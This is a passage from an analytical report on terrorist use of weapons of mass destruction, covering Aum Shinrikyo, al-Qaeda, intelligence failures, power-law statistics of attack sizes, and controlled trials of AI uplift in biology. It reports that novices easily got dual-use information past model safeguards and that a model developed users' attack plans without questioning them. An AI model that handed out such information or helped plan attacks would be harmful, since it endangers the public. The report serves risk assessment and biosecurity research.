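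Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that analysts rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so feel safer than they should. One of their cases is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who killed 77 people in 2011 and carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is good evidence that amateurs can teach themselves difficult laboratory work. But he was making an explosive, and Danzig would agree that chemistry can be learned from documents. Breivik's manifesto also recommended anthrax, but Bleek knows of no evidence that he obtained any.

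### Secrecy and obedience

A group that hides from the police cannot recruit specialists openly. According to the conclusions of Danzig's study, reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, Aum's leaders did most of the weapons work themselves. This kept the work secret but cut the programmes off from other members' skills. The cult also avoided ordinary suppliers of bacteria, presumably for fear that the police would trace an attack back to it.

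Asahara's authority helped to start the programmes, because he could assign people and money to them. It also gave power to people who judged the work badly. According to CNAS, the leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please him. Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult's Secret Search for Laser Weapons* quotes the cult's senior physician telling Danzig's team that "our activities depended simply on the mood of Asahara". Aum spent some of its effort on plans for plasma guns and giant mirrors in space.

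Even accidental police pressure did a lot of damage to the cult's weapons program. In 1990, police who did not know about the weapons arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It later moved work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Philip Egert, a reviewer in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), says the cult lost know-how in the move.

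The police could have done far more. They collected samples after the complaints in Kameido but did not test them until after the subway attack. They also had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons, but no Japanese law specifically banned manufacturing poison gas.

The police finally planned a large raid on Aum for 20 March 1995, but sympathisers in the armed forces warned the cult. The Senate investigators concluded that this warning prompted Aum to attack the subway on the day of the planned raid. An attack launched at short notice is a poor guide to what Aum could have done with more time, and according to Danzig's study, the cult's chemical programme was more capable than the attack suggested.

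Danzig took Aum's persistence as a warning, and Fox News quotes the study's conclusion that "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same." The sarin attacks support the first half of that conclusion only if 13 deaths in a crowded subway count as mass destruction. The attacks do show that a group can fail repeatedly, keep its members and eventually kill people. But Aum progressed by turning to chemistry. Its biological work began in 1990 and had produced no victims when the police closed the cult's laboratories in 1995.

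### Al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and ricin

Al-Qaeda's best-known contact among weapons scientists was Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, whom Pakistan had dismissed from its nuclear programme in 1999 over his militant views. According to Peter Bergen (2026) in *CTC Sentinel*, Mahmood met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan before September 2001 and showed him a sketch of a nuclear bomb. Bin Laden said he had the nuclear material for one. Bergen thinks the claim was almost certainly false and that al-Qaeda had probably bought radioactive waste.

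Material was the obvious barrier to building a bomb. Ackerman and Jacome report that experts consider making it too complex, costly and conspicuous for any known terrorist group, so al-Qaeda would have had to steal or buy it, and a better sketch of a bomb would not have helped with that. The group also allegedly tried to develop anthrax. *Anthrax revisited* cites American officials who said in late 2001 that this effort had failed, despite speculation that Russian scientists had helped. The invasion of Afghanistan then ended al-Qaeda's safe haven, so nobody knows what it might have achieved with several more years.

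Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq easily obtained chlorine for its truck bombs, because the chemical is widely used to treat water. But Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the network, told Bergen that people were dying in the blasts but that "fortunately nobody is dying from chlorine". The main barrier was delivery, which Ackerman and Jacome regard as a common obstacle for non-state groups, and often a harder one than obtaining the poison or germ. American forces also killed or captured many of the bomb makers, which gave the survivors little time to improve.

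The Islamic State had much greater resources than either. It had some 30,000 fighters, ruled more people than live in New York City, and could tax them as it liked. About 40,000 foreigners came to join it. Despite these resources, its mustard gas was weak compared with the gas that armies used in the First World War. A shortage of skilled chemists and a war on several fronts probably contributed. The group's goals were also limited, at least at first, since it used the gas mostly on the battlefield against Kurdish and other local forces.

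Would-be poisoners have often chosen ricin, which is easy to find and comes from castor beans. Bergen describes three plots by militants: Kamel Bourgass in Britain in 2003, a Tunisian man in Cologne in 2018, and a doctor in India in 2025. None of them got as far as using the poison, and they would probably have killed few people if they had, because ricin does not spread from person to person. Its most famous victim, the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov, died in 1978 after an assassin stabbed him with a poisoned umbrella.

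### Attackers with smaller goals

The largest biological attack by number of victims took place in Oregon in 1984, when followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people food poisoning. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that 45 of them went to hospital and none died, because the attackers wanted to make people ill for a short time, not kill them. Their record doesn't show whether they could have done more harm.

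The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, raise the same question. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who worked on biological weapons defence, sent them alone. He had the training, the laboratory and the bacteria. Ackerman and Jacome describe the anthrax as sophisticated but its delivery by envelope as unsophisticated. Some of the letters told the recipient to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. Ivins probably wanted to frighten people, but he killed himself in 2008 before any trial, so nobody can be sure of his aims.

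### Why most attackers use simple weapons

Biological attacks make up about 0.02% of terrorist attacks, according to an estimate quoted in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. A lack of educated recruits does not explain why they are so rare. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks from 1993 to 2005, which used bombs and hijacked aircraft. More than half of the jihadists had been to university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering.

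For most attackers, choosing conventional weapons over biological ones was sensible. Suppose a plotter thinks a shooting has an 80% chance of killing ten people and a biological attack has a 1% chance of killing 500. The shooting would kill eight people on average and the biological attack five. The biological plot would also take longer and give the police more time to find it.

Bergen cites two attacks that took little skill. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot dead 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. About a tenth as many died from the anthrax letters, although Ivins was one of the country's leading experts on biological weapons. Attacking with a truck takes even less skill than a shooting, and in 2017 one man with a truck killed eight people in Manhattan.

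Comparing Orlando with Ivins's attack is a little unfair, because Orlando was the deadliest of many attacks with simple weapons and Ivins may not have wanted a high death toll. But the comparison still explains why a person who wants to kill strangers, and has no special interest in germs or poisons, will usually buy a gun. Aum was different because Asahara was fascinated by exotic weapons for their own sake.

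This preference depends on each weapon's chance of success. In the invented example, the biological attack kills more people on average than the gun once its chance of success passes 1.6%. Above that threshold, a plotter who cared only about the number of deaths would choose the biological attack, though a cautious one would still choose the gun. Attackers' past habits are therefore weak evidence about what they would do if AI made the harder weapons easier to produce.

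### How far do these cases generalise?

Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons, Aum's effort and the anthrax letters. If half of all such efforts killed thousands of people, there would still be a one-in-four chance that neither of the first two did. The Maryland database lists 107 biological cases, but many of them add little evidence because they involved simple toxins such as ricin, which could hardly have killed thousands.

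Secrecy hides other cases. The police had samples from Kameido for nearly two years without learning that Aum had released anthrax bacteria over a residential area. If the subway attack had not led them to investigate the cult, the release might have remained an unexplained bad smell. Nearly all the missing cases are failures, since people would notice an attack that killed thousands. Counting them would raise the number of attempts and lower the success rate. Danzig's study warns that its own reconstruction has gaps, even though it was done years later with the help of the people involved.

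Ivins is the most important exception. If the FBI was right, one trained person with access to a government laboratory made a dangerous biological agent, which a cult with $1 billion had failed to do. None of the barriers that stopped Aum applied to him, because he already had the bacteria and the tacit knowledge, did not need to recruit anyone, and had a job that gave him a reason to be in the laboratory.

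Many more people have relevant skills today. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could already engineer a virus capable of starting an epidemic, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000. The main protection is that hardly any of them want to. Aum's failures show how hard the work is for people without the right training, but they give little idea of what a skilled insider could do if he wanted to kill as many people as possible.

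## Which threats were underestimated, and how should rare, very large attacks be weighed?

American officials underestimated al-Qaeda in 2001 despite many warnings. *The System Was Blinking Red* (2004), a chapter of the official 9/11 Commission report, describes briefings in spring 2001 with titles such as "Bin Ladin planning multiple operations". On 6 August President Bush received an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". It was the 36th item related to bin Laden or al-Qaeda in his daily briefing that year, according to an excerpt from the report published in War on the Rocks.

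Older warnings were more specific about targets. In another chapter, *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the Commission recounts that a 1995 joint estimate by the intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation as vulnerable. The 1997 update mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. The agencies produced no further national estimate on terrorism before the September 11 attacks.

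Al-Qaeda was neglected partly because the group and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, complained that some officials in effect treated al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every 18 to 24 months. That was about right as a base rate. Clarke thought the danger was much greater, but even he asked Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to imagine the day after an attack that killed "hundreds".

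Officials had also considered the possibility of attackers using aircraft as weapons. In 1998 the agencies received a report of a Libyan plot to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center, but could not corroborate it. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration judged a suicide hijacking unlikely because they expected hijackers to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, then dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea.

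The 9/11 Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It found that analysts had regularly applied the standard methods for anticipating surprise attacks to only one part of the al-Qaeda threat, the group's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which it turned out not to have.

Hindsight makes the right warnings look easier to spot than they were. Clarke testified that there were tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands. Suppose ten out of 100,000 warnings concerned real plots, and analysts had a test that flagged 90% of those and only 1% of the rest. The test would have flagged nine real warnings and about 1,000 false ones. But some precautions work without identifying the right warning. Locked cockpit doors, at $40 million a year, would have made every kind of hijacking harder.

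### Aum, the Islamic State and Hamas

American officials paid even less attention to Aum Shinrikyo. The Senate investigators found that no American intelligence or law enforcement agency had considered the cult dangerous before it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Japanese police had more evidence, but after the sarin attack in Matsumoto in 1994, they spent months investigating a local man who had reported the gas and whose wife was one of the victims. They were also reluctant to pursue a registered religious organisation.

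American leaders knew much more about the Islamic State. In January 2014, soon after the group's fighters entered Fallujah, *The New Yorker* published an interview in which President Obama compared such groups to a junior basketball team wearing professional uniforms. The next month, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that the Islamic State would probably try to take territory in Iraq and Syria that year. In June, the group captured Mosul from a much larger Iraqi force. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later said that his agencies had underestimated the group and overestimated the Iraqi army.

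Israel had the most detailed warning. More than a year before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas battle plan that closely resembled it, *The New York Times* reported that November. Officials considered the plan beyond Hamas's abilities. When an analyst warned in July 2023 that Hamas had rehearsed a very similar attack, a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The Israeli army's own inquiry found that the army had believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war.

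### Probability, scale or attention?

These cases involve different errors. Aum was missed mainly because hardly anyone was estimating the danger at all. Before September 11, officials expected an attack but misjudged its scale and method. Officials also expected the Islamic State to attack, but they misjudged the defenders, so their error was in the vulnerability term of RAND's formula. Israel misread both Hamas's intentions and its capabilities, so it misjudged how likely an attack was and how large it could be.

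In all four cases, officials judged a group largely by what it, or groups like it, had already done. The economist Thomas Schelling described this habit in his preface to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, writing that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (quoted by Bergen in CTC Sentinel).

A group's record is a poor guide to the size of its next attack. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point cites a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that larger and more experienced groups attacked more often, but their individual attacks were no deadlier. Large attacks were as likely to come from small groups as from large ones. This is a reason not to dismiss a group because it is small or has killed few people so far, but it doesn't make any particular small group likely to carry out a massacre. Cases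 like these four include only groups that went on to do something terrible, and most groups with modest records never do.

The same institutions also overestimated threats after a shock. Bergen argues that senior Bush administration officials discounted al-Qaeda because they were preoccupied with states such as Iraq. After September 11 they became so worried about terrorists with WMD that Vice President Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit, and their old preoccupation with Iraq then helped lead to the invasion. The intelligence agencies had likewise underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002. Raising every estimate because of past surprises would therefore have made some of the worst errors worse. It would be better to allow for attacks much larger than any so far and to estimate how rare they are.

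### How attack sizes are distributed

A few months before September 11, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center wrote that "catastrophic" terrorism would not account for most of the terrorism the United States was likely to face, or for most of its costs. He was right about the number of attacks, but a few very large ones can account for much of the cost. Whether they do depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger.

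Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, measured this for 9,101 deadly attacks around the world between 1968 and mid-2006. The average attack killed 4.35 people, while the one on the World Trade Center killed 2,749. Among attacks that killed at least 12 people, the sizes closely followed a power law:

*chance that an attack kills exactly x people ∝ x^(−α)*

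The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent, α, determines how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger, and Clauset and colleagues estimated it at 2.38. To show how strange such a distribution is, they point out that if Americans' heights followed a power law with roughly the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

For attacks that kill *at least* a given number, the exponent is smaller by one. If α is 2.4, attacks at least ten times as large are rarer by a factor of

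*10^(2.4 − 1) = 10^1.4 ≈ 25*

Under the power law, attacks that are ten times as deadly are 25 times as rare, so each tenfold range of death tolls adds 10/25, or about 40%, as many expected deaths as the range below it. For example, for a thousand attacks that each kill at least 10 people, the power law implies about 21,000 deaths from attacks that kill 10 to 100, 8,400 from those that kill 100 to 1,000, and 3,300 from those that kill 1,000 to 10,000. Only one or two of the thousand attacks would kill more than 1,000 people, but they would cause about 16% of expected deaths.

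With an exponent of exactly 2, each tenfold band of attack sizes would add as many expected deaths as the band below it. With a lower exponent, each would add more. In either case, the sum would grow without limit as larger bands were included, so the average attack size would be infinite. In practice, the average of the recorded attacks would jump whenever an attack was much larger than any before it.

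Some estimates are close to this boundary or below it. Counting injuries as well as deaths, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 2.02 for attacks in rich countries and 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks. The second figure comes from only 19 attacks, which is too few to conclude that biological attacks have no average size. One of the 19, the sarin attack in Tokyo, accounts for nearly all the casualties, and Clauset and colleagues note that the database exaggerates its toll.

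The average death toll of an attack must be finite, because an attack cannot kill more people than there are. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies this limit to wars, whose death tolls are so heavy-tailed that their average at first seems infinite. With the world's population as the upper bound, the true average is at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars. The record understates the average because it probably does not yet include the worst war that could happen. The same reasoning applies to terrorism, although the upper bound is far lower for a truck bomb than for a contagious virus.

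### How likely was an attack as large as September 11?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a similar distribution to ask whether the attack on the World Trade Center was surprising. They had data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed at least 10 people. With an exponent of 2.4, the chance that one of those 994 kills at least 2,749 is

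*(2,749 / 10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.000385*

or about 1 in 2,600. The expected number of such attacks among 994 is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

Their full method allows for uncertainty about the exponent. They removed the World Trade Center attack from the data, drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the largest attacks in each sample, and averaged the resulting probabilities. The power law gave 30%, or 35% when they also estimated from the data where the tail begins. They also tried two curves that eventually fall faster than a power law, the stretched exponential, which gave 19%, and the log-normal, which gave 11%.

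Clauset and Woodard conclude that an attack as large as September 11 was not a statistical outlier, a label they suggest reserving for events with a probability below about 1%. They found a similar risk when they used only attacks from before 1998. Someone who made this calculation before September 11 would have thought such an attack quite possible somewhere in the world within a few decades, and would have had less reason for alarm afterwards. An estimate that already allows for very large attacks should change less after one happens.

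They also forecast the chance of another attack as large between 2012 and 2021. If there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, the three curves gave a chance of 19% to 46%. The range was 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year and 64% to 94% with 10,000. No attack that large took place. With 2,000 attacks a year, the curves gave that outcome a 54% to 81% chance, so it does little to confirm or refute them.

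The attack of 7 October 2023 is harder to place on this scale. On a power law with an exponent of 2.4, attacks that kill at least 1,200 people should be about three times as common as attacks that kill at least 2,749. But the database counts an attack on one target in one city on one day as a single event, so September 11 appears as three attacks. Under that rule, 7 October would be many separate attacks, each with far fewer than 1,200 deaths. The size of the largest attacks therefore depends partly on how one attack is separated from the next.

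### The dispute over the tail

The journal published six comments on the paper, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The most damaging was by Reich and Porter (2013), who fitted a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. Their answer depended on the minimum size of attack they included. The table compares their results with those of Clauset and Woodard, all from curves fitted without September 11.

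| Analysis | Curve | Attacks included | Chance of an attack as large as September 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Woodard | Power law | At least 10 deaths (994) | 30% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Stretched exponential | At least 10 deaths (994) | 19% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Log-normal | At least 10 deaths (994) | 11% |
| Reich and Porter | Generalised Pareto | More than 10 deaths (853) | 9% |
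| Reich and Porter | Generalised Pareto | More than 50 deaths (102) | 1% |
| Reich and Porter | Generalised Pareto | More than 100 deaths (33) | Almost 0 |

Reich and Porter prefer the higher thresholds. They compare the problem to forecasting extreme rain in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms produce most of the rain but tropical storms produce most of the extremes. Forecasters might learn little about hurricanes from records of thunderstorms, and Reich and Porter similarly doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to September 11.

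Mohler (2013) found a similar problem with bombings, which Clauset and Woodard considered the most likely kind of attack to reach that size, with a probability of 37%. The single power law fitted medium-sized bombings well but the largest 40 to 50 badly. When Mohler fitted a separate curve to the 43 largest, the probability fell to about 4%. Mohler also asked whether every kind of weapon can kill as many people as the power law allows. With an exponent of 2.4, the largest of 994 attacks has a 1% chance of killing 37,000 people or more, which is hard to imagine with knives or guns.

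In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard reply that a flexible curve fitted to a few dozen attacks may reflect chance variation. They prefer the power law partly because researchers have proposed mechanisms that would produce it, though nobody has shown which mechanism, if any, is right. They concede that there is no clear statistical rule for choosing the threshold.

The data cannot settle this. With an exponent of 2.4, the power law predicts about 40 attacks with more than 100 deaths. Excluding September 11, there were 33, and chance could easily explain the shortfall. The stated margins of error may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran six tests of Clauset and Woodard's method on simulated data. In two of them, the 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

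Another objection is that the calculation treats all attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Gill (2013) notes that home-grown terrorism has declined sharply in Western Europe since groups such as the Provisional IRA disappeared, while other regions have become more violent. A worldwide average may therefore not describe any particular country. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), the power law holds within each type of weapon, but not within each region. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) reports that there is too little data on the United States or Britain to analyse either country's extreme attacks separately. Clauset and Woodard's own estimate for rich countries is 3% when they fit the model to all attacks and 23% when they fit it only to those with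 at least 10 deaths.

Yet even if September 11 was an outlier, that does not make another attack like it unlikely. Reich and Porter's curve gives almost no chance to an attack that happened, so a forecast based on it must leave out whatever process produced that attack. If that process was separate from ordinary terrorism, the best evidence of its rate is one attack in 40 years, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 7 years to one every 1,600 years. A forecaster who treats the attack as an aberration therefore knows less about the risk than one who treats it as a rare extreme of ordinary terrorism.

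### What models of rare events can predict

The Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, whether models could anticipate catastrophic terrorism. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) reports that no credible method existed for predicting particular WMD attacks. Nobody can test a model of an event that has never happened until the event occurs, and by then it is too late to intervene. JASON thought it was a mistake to use such models without the usual scientific tests, as some people had argued the urgency of the danger justified.

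JASON was more hopeful about estimating the risk over long periods, as seismologists do. Nobody can say when the next large earthquake will come, but small ones are common, and earthquake sizes follow a power law that helps engineers write building codes. For terrorism, JASON suggested that a useful model should predict small attacks, which are frequent enough to test its predictions, and specify exactly how the frequency of small attacks relates to the frequency of large ones. Its users should then ask whether the large attacks belong to the same distribution.

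As an example, JASON used the 2007 study by Clauset and colleagues to calculate a 23% chance of an attack as large as September 11 between 1968 and 2006, and a 7% chance in the following decade. (JASON also writes that attacks ten times as deadly are about 240 times less likely. That is true of exact death tolls. For attacks of at least a given size, its own formula gives about 24.)

The 7% estimate assumes that terrorists will keep attacking at the same average rate, an assumption JASON calls naive. White (2013), also commenting on Clauset and Woodard, uses assassinations of American presidents to show the danger of relying on past rates. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecast based on past frequency would have been zero for the next 40 years. Assassins then killed three presidents in 36 years. A forecaster in 1902 would have expected about five more assassinations in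 the twentieth century, but there was only one.

JASON also considered the argument of Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, that the worst events are fundamentally unpredictable and that relying on past data creates false comfort. It disagreed that September 11 was unforeseeable, because the attack looks that way only if one assumes that attack sizes follow a bell curve. But it agreed that data on past attacks cannot reveal the risk from a weapon terrorists have never used. A nuclear attack might be much more likely than the power law for bombs and guns implies, just as an asteroid could cause a far larger shock than earthquake records suggest.

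Biological weapons raise the same problem. JASON asked whether a large biological attack belongs to the same distribution as small ones, and proposed collecting data on hoaxes, stated intentions, attempts to obtain restricted materials and failed attacks to see whether they predict more serious attacks. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of a chemical or biological attack as large as September 11 at 2.3% over the 40 years from 1968 to 2007, with a range of 0 to 8.5%. That estimate is based on how rarely people used such weapons in that period, so it would not account for a new method that made them easier to produce.

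### What the largest attacks add to the expected loss

Heavy tails matter for Mueller and Stewart's break-even calculation, because it treats September 11 as a loss of fixed size. On a power law, an attack *at least* as large as September 11 is larger on average by a factor of

*(α − 1) / (α − 2)*

which is 3.5 when α is 2.4. If losses rise in proportion to deaths, the number of such attacks needed to justify the extra $75 billion a year is 3.5 times smaller.

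Mueller and Stewart's break-even rate of three attacks every four years assumes no counterterrorism. With the older security measures and an alert public, the break-even rate falls to about one attack every two and a half years. Allowing for rare, very large attacks lowers it further, to one every eight or nine years. Clauset and Woodard's highest estimate of the chance of such an attack between 1968 and 2007 is 56%, from fitting each type of weapon separately, which implies about one every 50 years worldwide. Even their 46% forecast for 2012 to 2021 implies only one every 16 years, and few of the world's attacks take place in the United States. Allowing for very large attacks therefore strengthens the case for the spending, but not enough to justify it.

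This result is very sensitive to the exponent. At 2.2, which some of Clauset and Woodard's samples gave, the factor is 6, and one attack every 14 or 15 years would justify the spending. At 2.02, the estimate for rich countries, the factor is 51, and one every 120 years or so would be enough. But a factor of 51 means that the average attack at least as large as September 11 would kill about 140,000 people. Hijacked airliners and truck bombs cannot kill that many people, so the power law must stop holding below that size unless terrorists acquire a different kind of weapon. How likely that is depends on what such a weapon requires and how many people who want one could make it, so data on past bombings and shootings cannot show it.

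## How much does AI help people do dangerous biology, and did experts predict it?

Aum Shinrikyo had money and science graduates but could not grow a dangerous germ. If AI can supply the missing skill, Aum's failure is a poor guide to what a similar group could do now. The most direct test is a randomised trial in which researchers give AI to some people, leave others with only the internet, and compare the results.

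RAND and OpenAI ran early trials of this kind in 2024. Participants worked on plans for biological attacks, and neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from AI. The models they tested are now long out of date, and participants didn't have to carry out a plan in a laboratory.

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The trial ran for eight weeks, with a four-hour session every weekday.

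The tasks imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, joining pieces of DNA into larger rings, and using cells to produce the virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some irrelevant, but no instructions. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

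Only nine people completed all three core tasks. Four were in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%).

### What the trial could have missed

The AI users were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those without AI, but so few people succeeded that the true effect could be quite different, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the results are compatible with AI reducing it to below 2% or raising it to 17%.

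Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In the internet group, only 6.6% succeeded. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need at least 300 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting a doubling.

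The result is therefore strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virus makers, but weak evidence that they did not double novices' chance of success. Other things being equal, doubling that chance would double the expected loss from novices' attempts.

Other measurements favoured the AI group. In the cell culture task, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. This difference just missed statistical significance, even on a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference on the same test. AI users also finished this task about six days earlier on average. Across four tasks, the researchers tracked 22 stages, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the AI group.

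Someone who gets through an early stage is more likely to reach the later ones, so the 21 stages are not independent pieces of evidence. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the measurements as a whole fit a modest benefit better than no benefit.

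It is harder to say whether the trial overstates or understates how useful AI would be to an attacker. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one process. A real attacker would have to get the laboratory and materials, do the full work, and join the steps, and AI might help with some of this. Participants also could not study at home or get help from other people, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that the design deliberately made conditions very hard for novices.

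A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten employees, had a similar outcome. People with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant.

### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets. Some were multiple-choice questions about virology, while others required programming or designing a procedure, and the longest allowed 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had answered the same questions without AI on four of the test sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

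The fourfold increase in accuracy started from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the AI users still got most answers wrong. (That is a 3.4-fold increase, so the 4.16 figure probably comes from a statistical model rather than the plain averages.) The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them, so the novices must have rejected some correct answers or asked in ways that produced worse ones. Safeguards did little to hinder the novices, since nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could also be used in a weapons programme.

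Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain at a computer, and Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in the laboratory, though both studies tested novices with models from about the same time. These results are compatible because the first study measured whether people could find the right answer, while the second measured whether they could find a series of right answers and put them into practice.

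### Trials with trained biologists

Someone who already knows how to work in a laboratory may be more dangerous with AI than a novice. Developers have tested this with written exercises. Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in biological weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the attempt fail.

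The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet. But even the best procedure had two critical errors, so none would have worked as written.

The averages are unreliable with groups this small. Biologists using Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, made only 5.6 errors. Anthropic points out that they could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. The difference could also be due to chance. Either way, a fall from 6.6 errors to 4.3 is weaker evidence of progress than it looks.

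It is also unclear how much safety the remaining errors provide, since a group with one good virologist might spot and correct two mistakes. Anthropic adds that a perfect procedure would still leave a large gap between writing the steps and carrying them out, because this work is difficult even for experts.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much better because of the model. The model sometimes elaborated on a user's hopeless idea without questioning it.

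A later exercise shows more clearly what AI can do for someone with general training. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes five teams that had 16 hours to find a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. All the teams used the model, with help from people skilled at using AI. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

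The exercise had no group without AI, so it does not show how much of this performance came from the model. It also tested only planning. But it suggests that AI can make up for much of what a trained biologist doesn't know about a neighbouring field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, also considers this plausible.

Anthropic has become more worried about its models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that the company treats several of them as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could also "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These cautious judgements are based on tests, expert opinion and written plans, which do not prove that the models would enable an attack.

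No one appears to have published a trial of whether AI helps experienced biologists in the laboratory. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a commentary on the Active Site trial, argues that novices are the wrong people to study because experts will reach dangerous abilities first. The anthrax letters support this concern, if the FBI was right that a government scientist sent them. But novices far outnumber experts, so a small increase in their chance of success could also matter.

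### What the forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their predictions with the results. The table also includes the figures the trial's designers used to decide how many people to recruit.

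| | Complete the core tasks without AI | Complete the core tasks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts, who make up the rest of the 77, fell between the superforecasters and the virologists.

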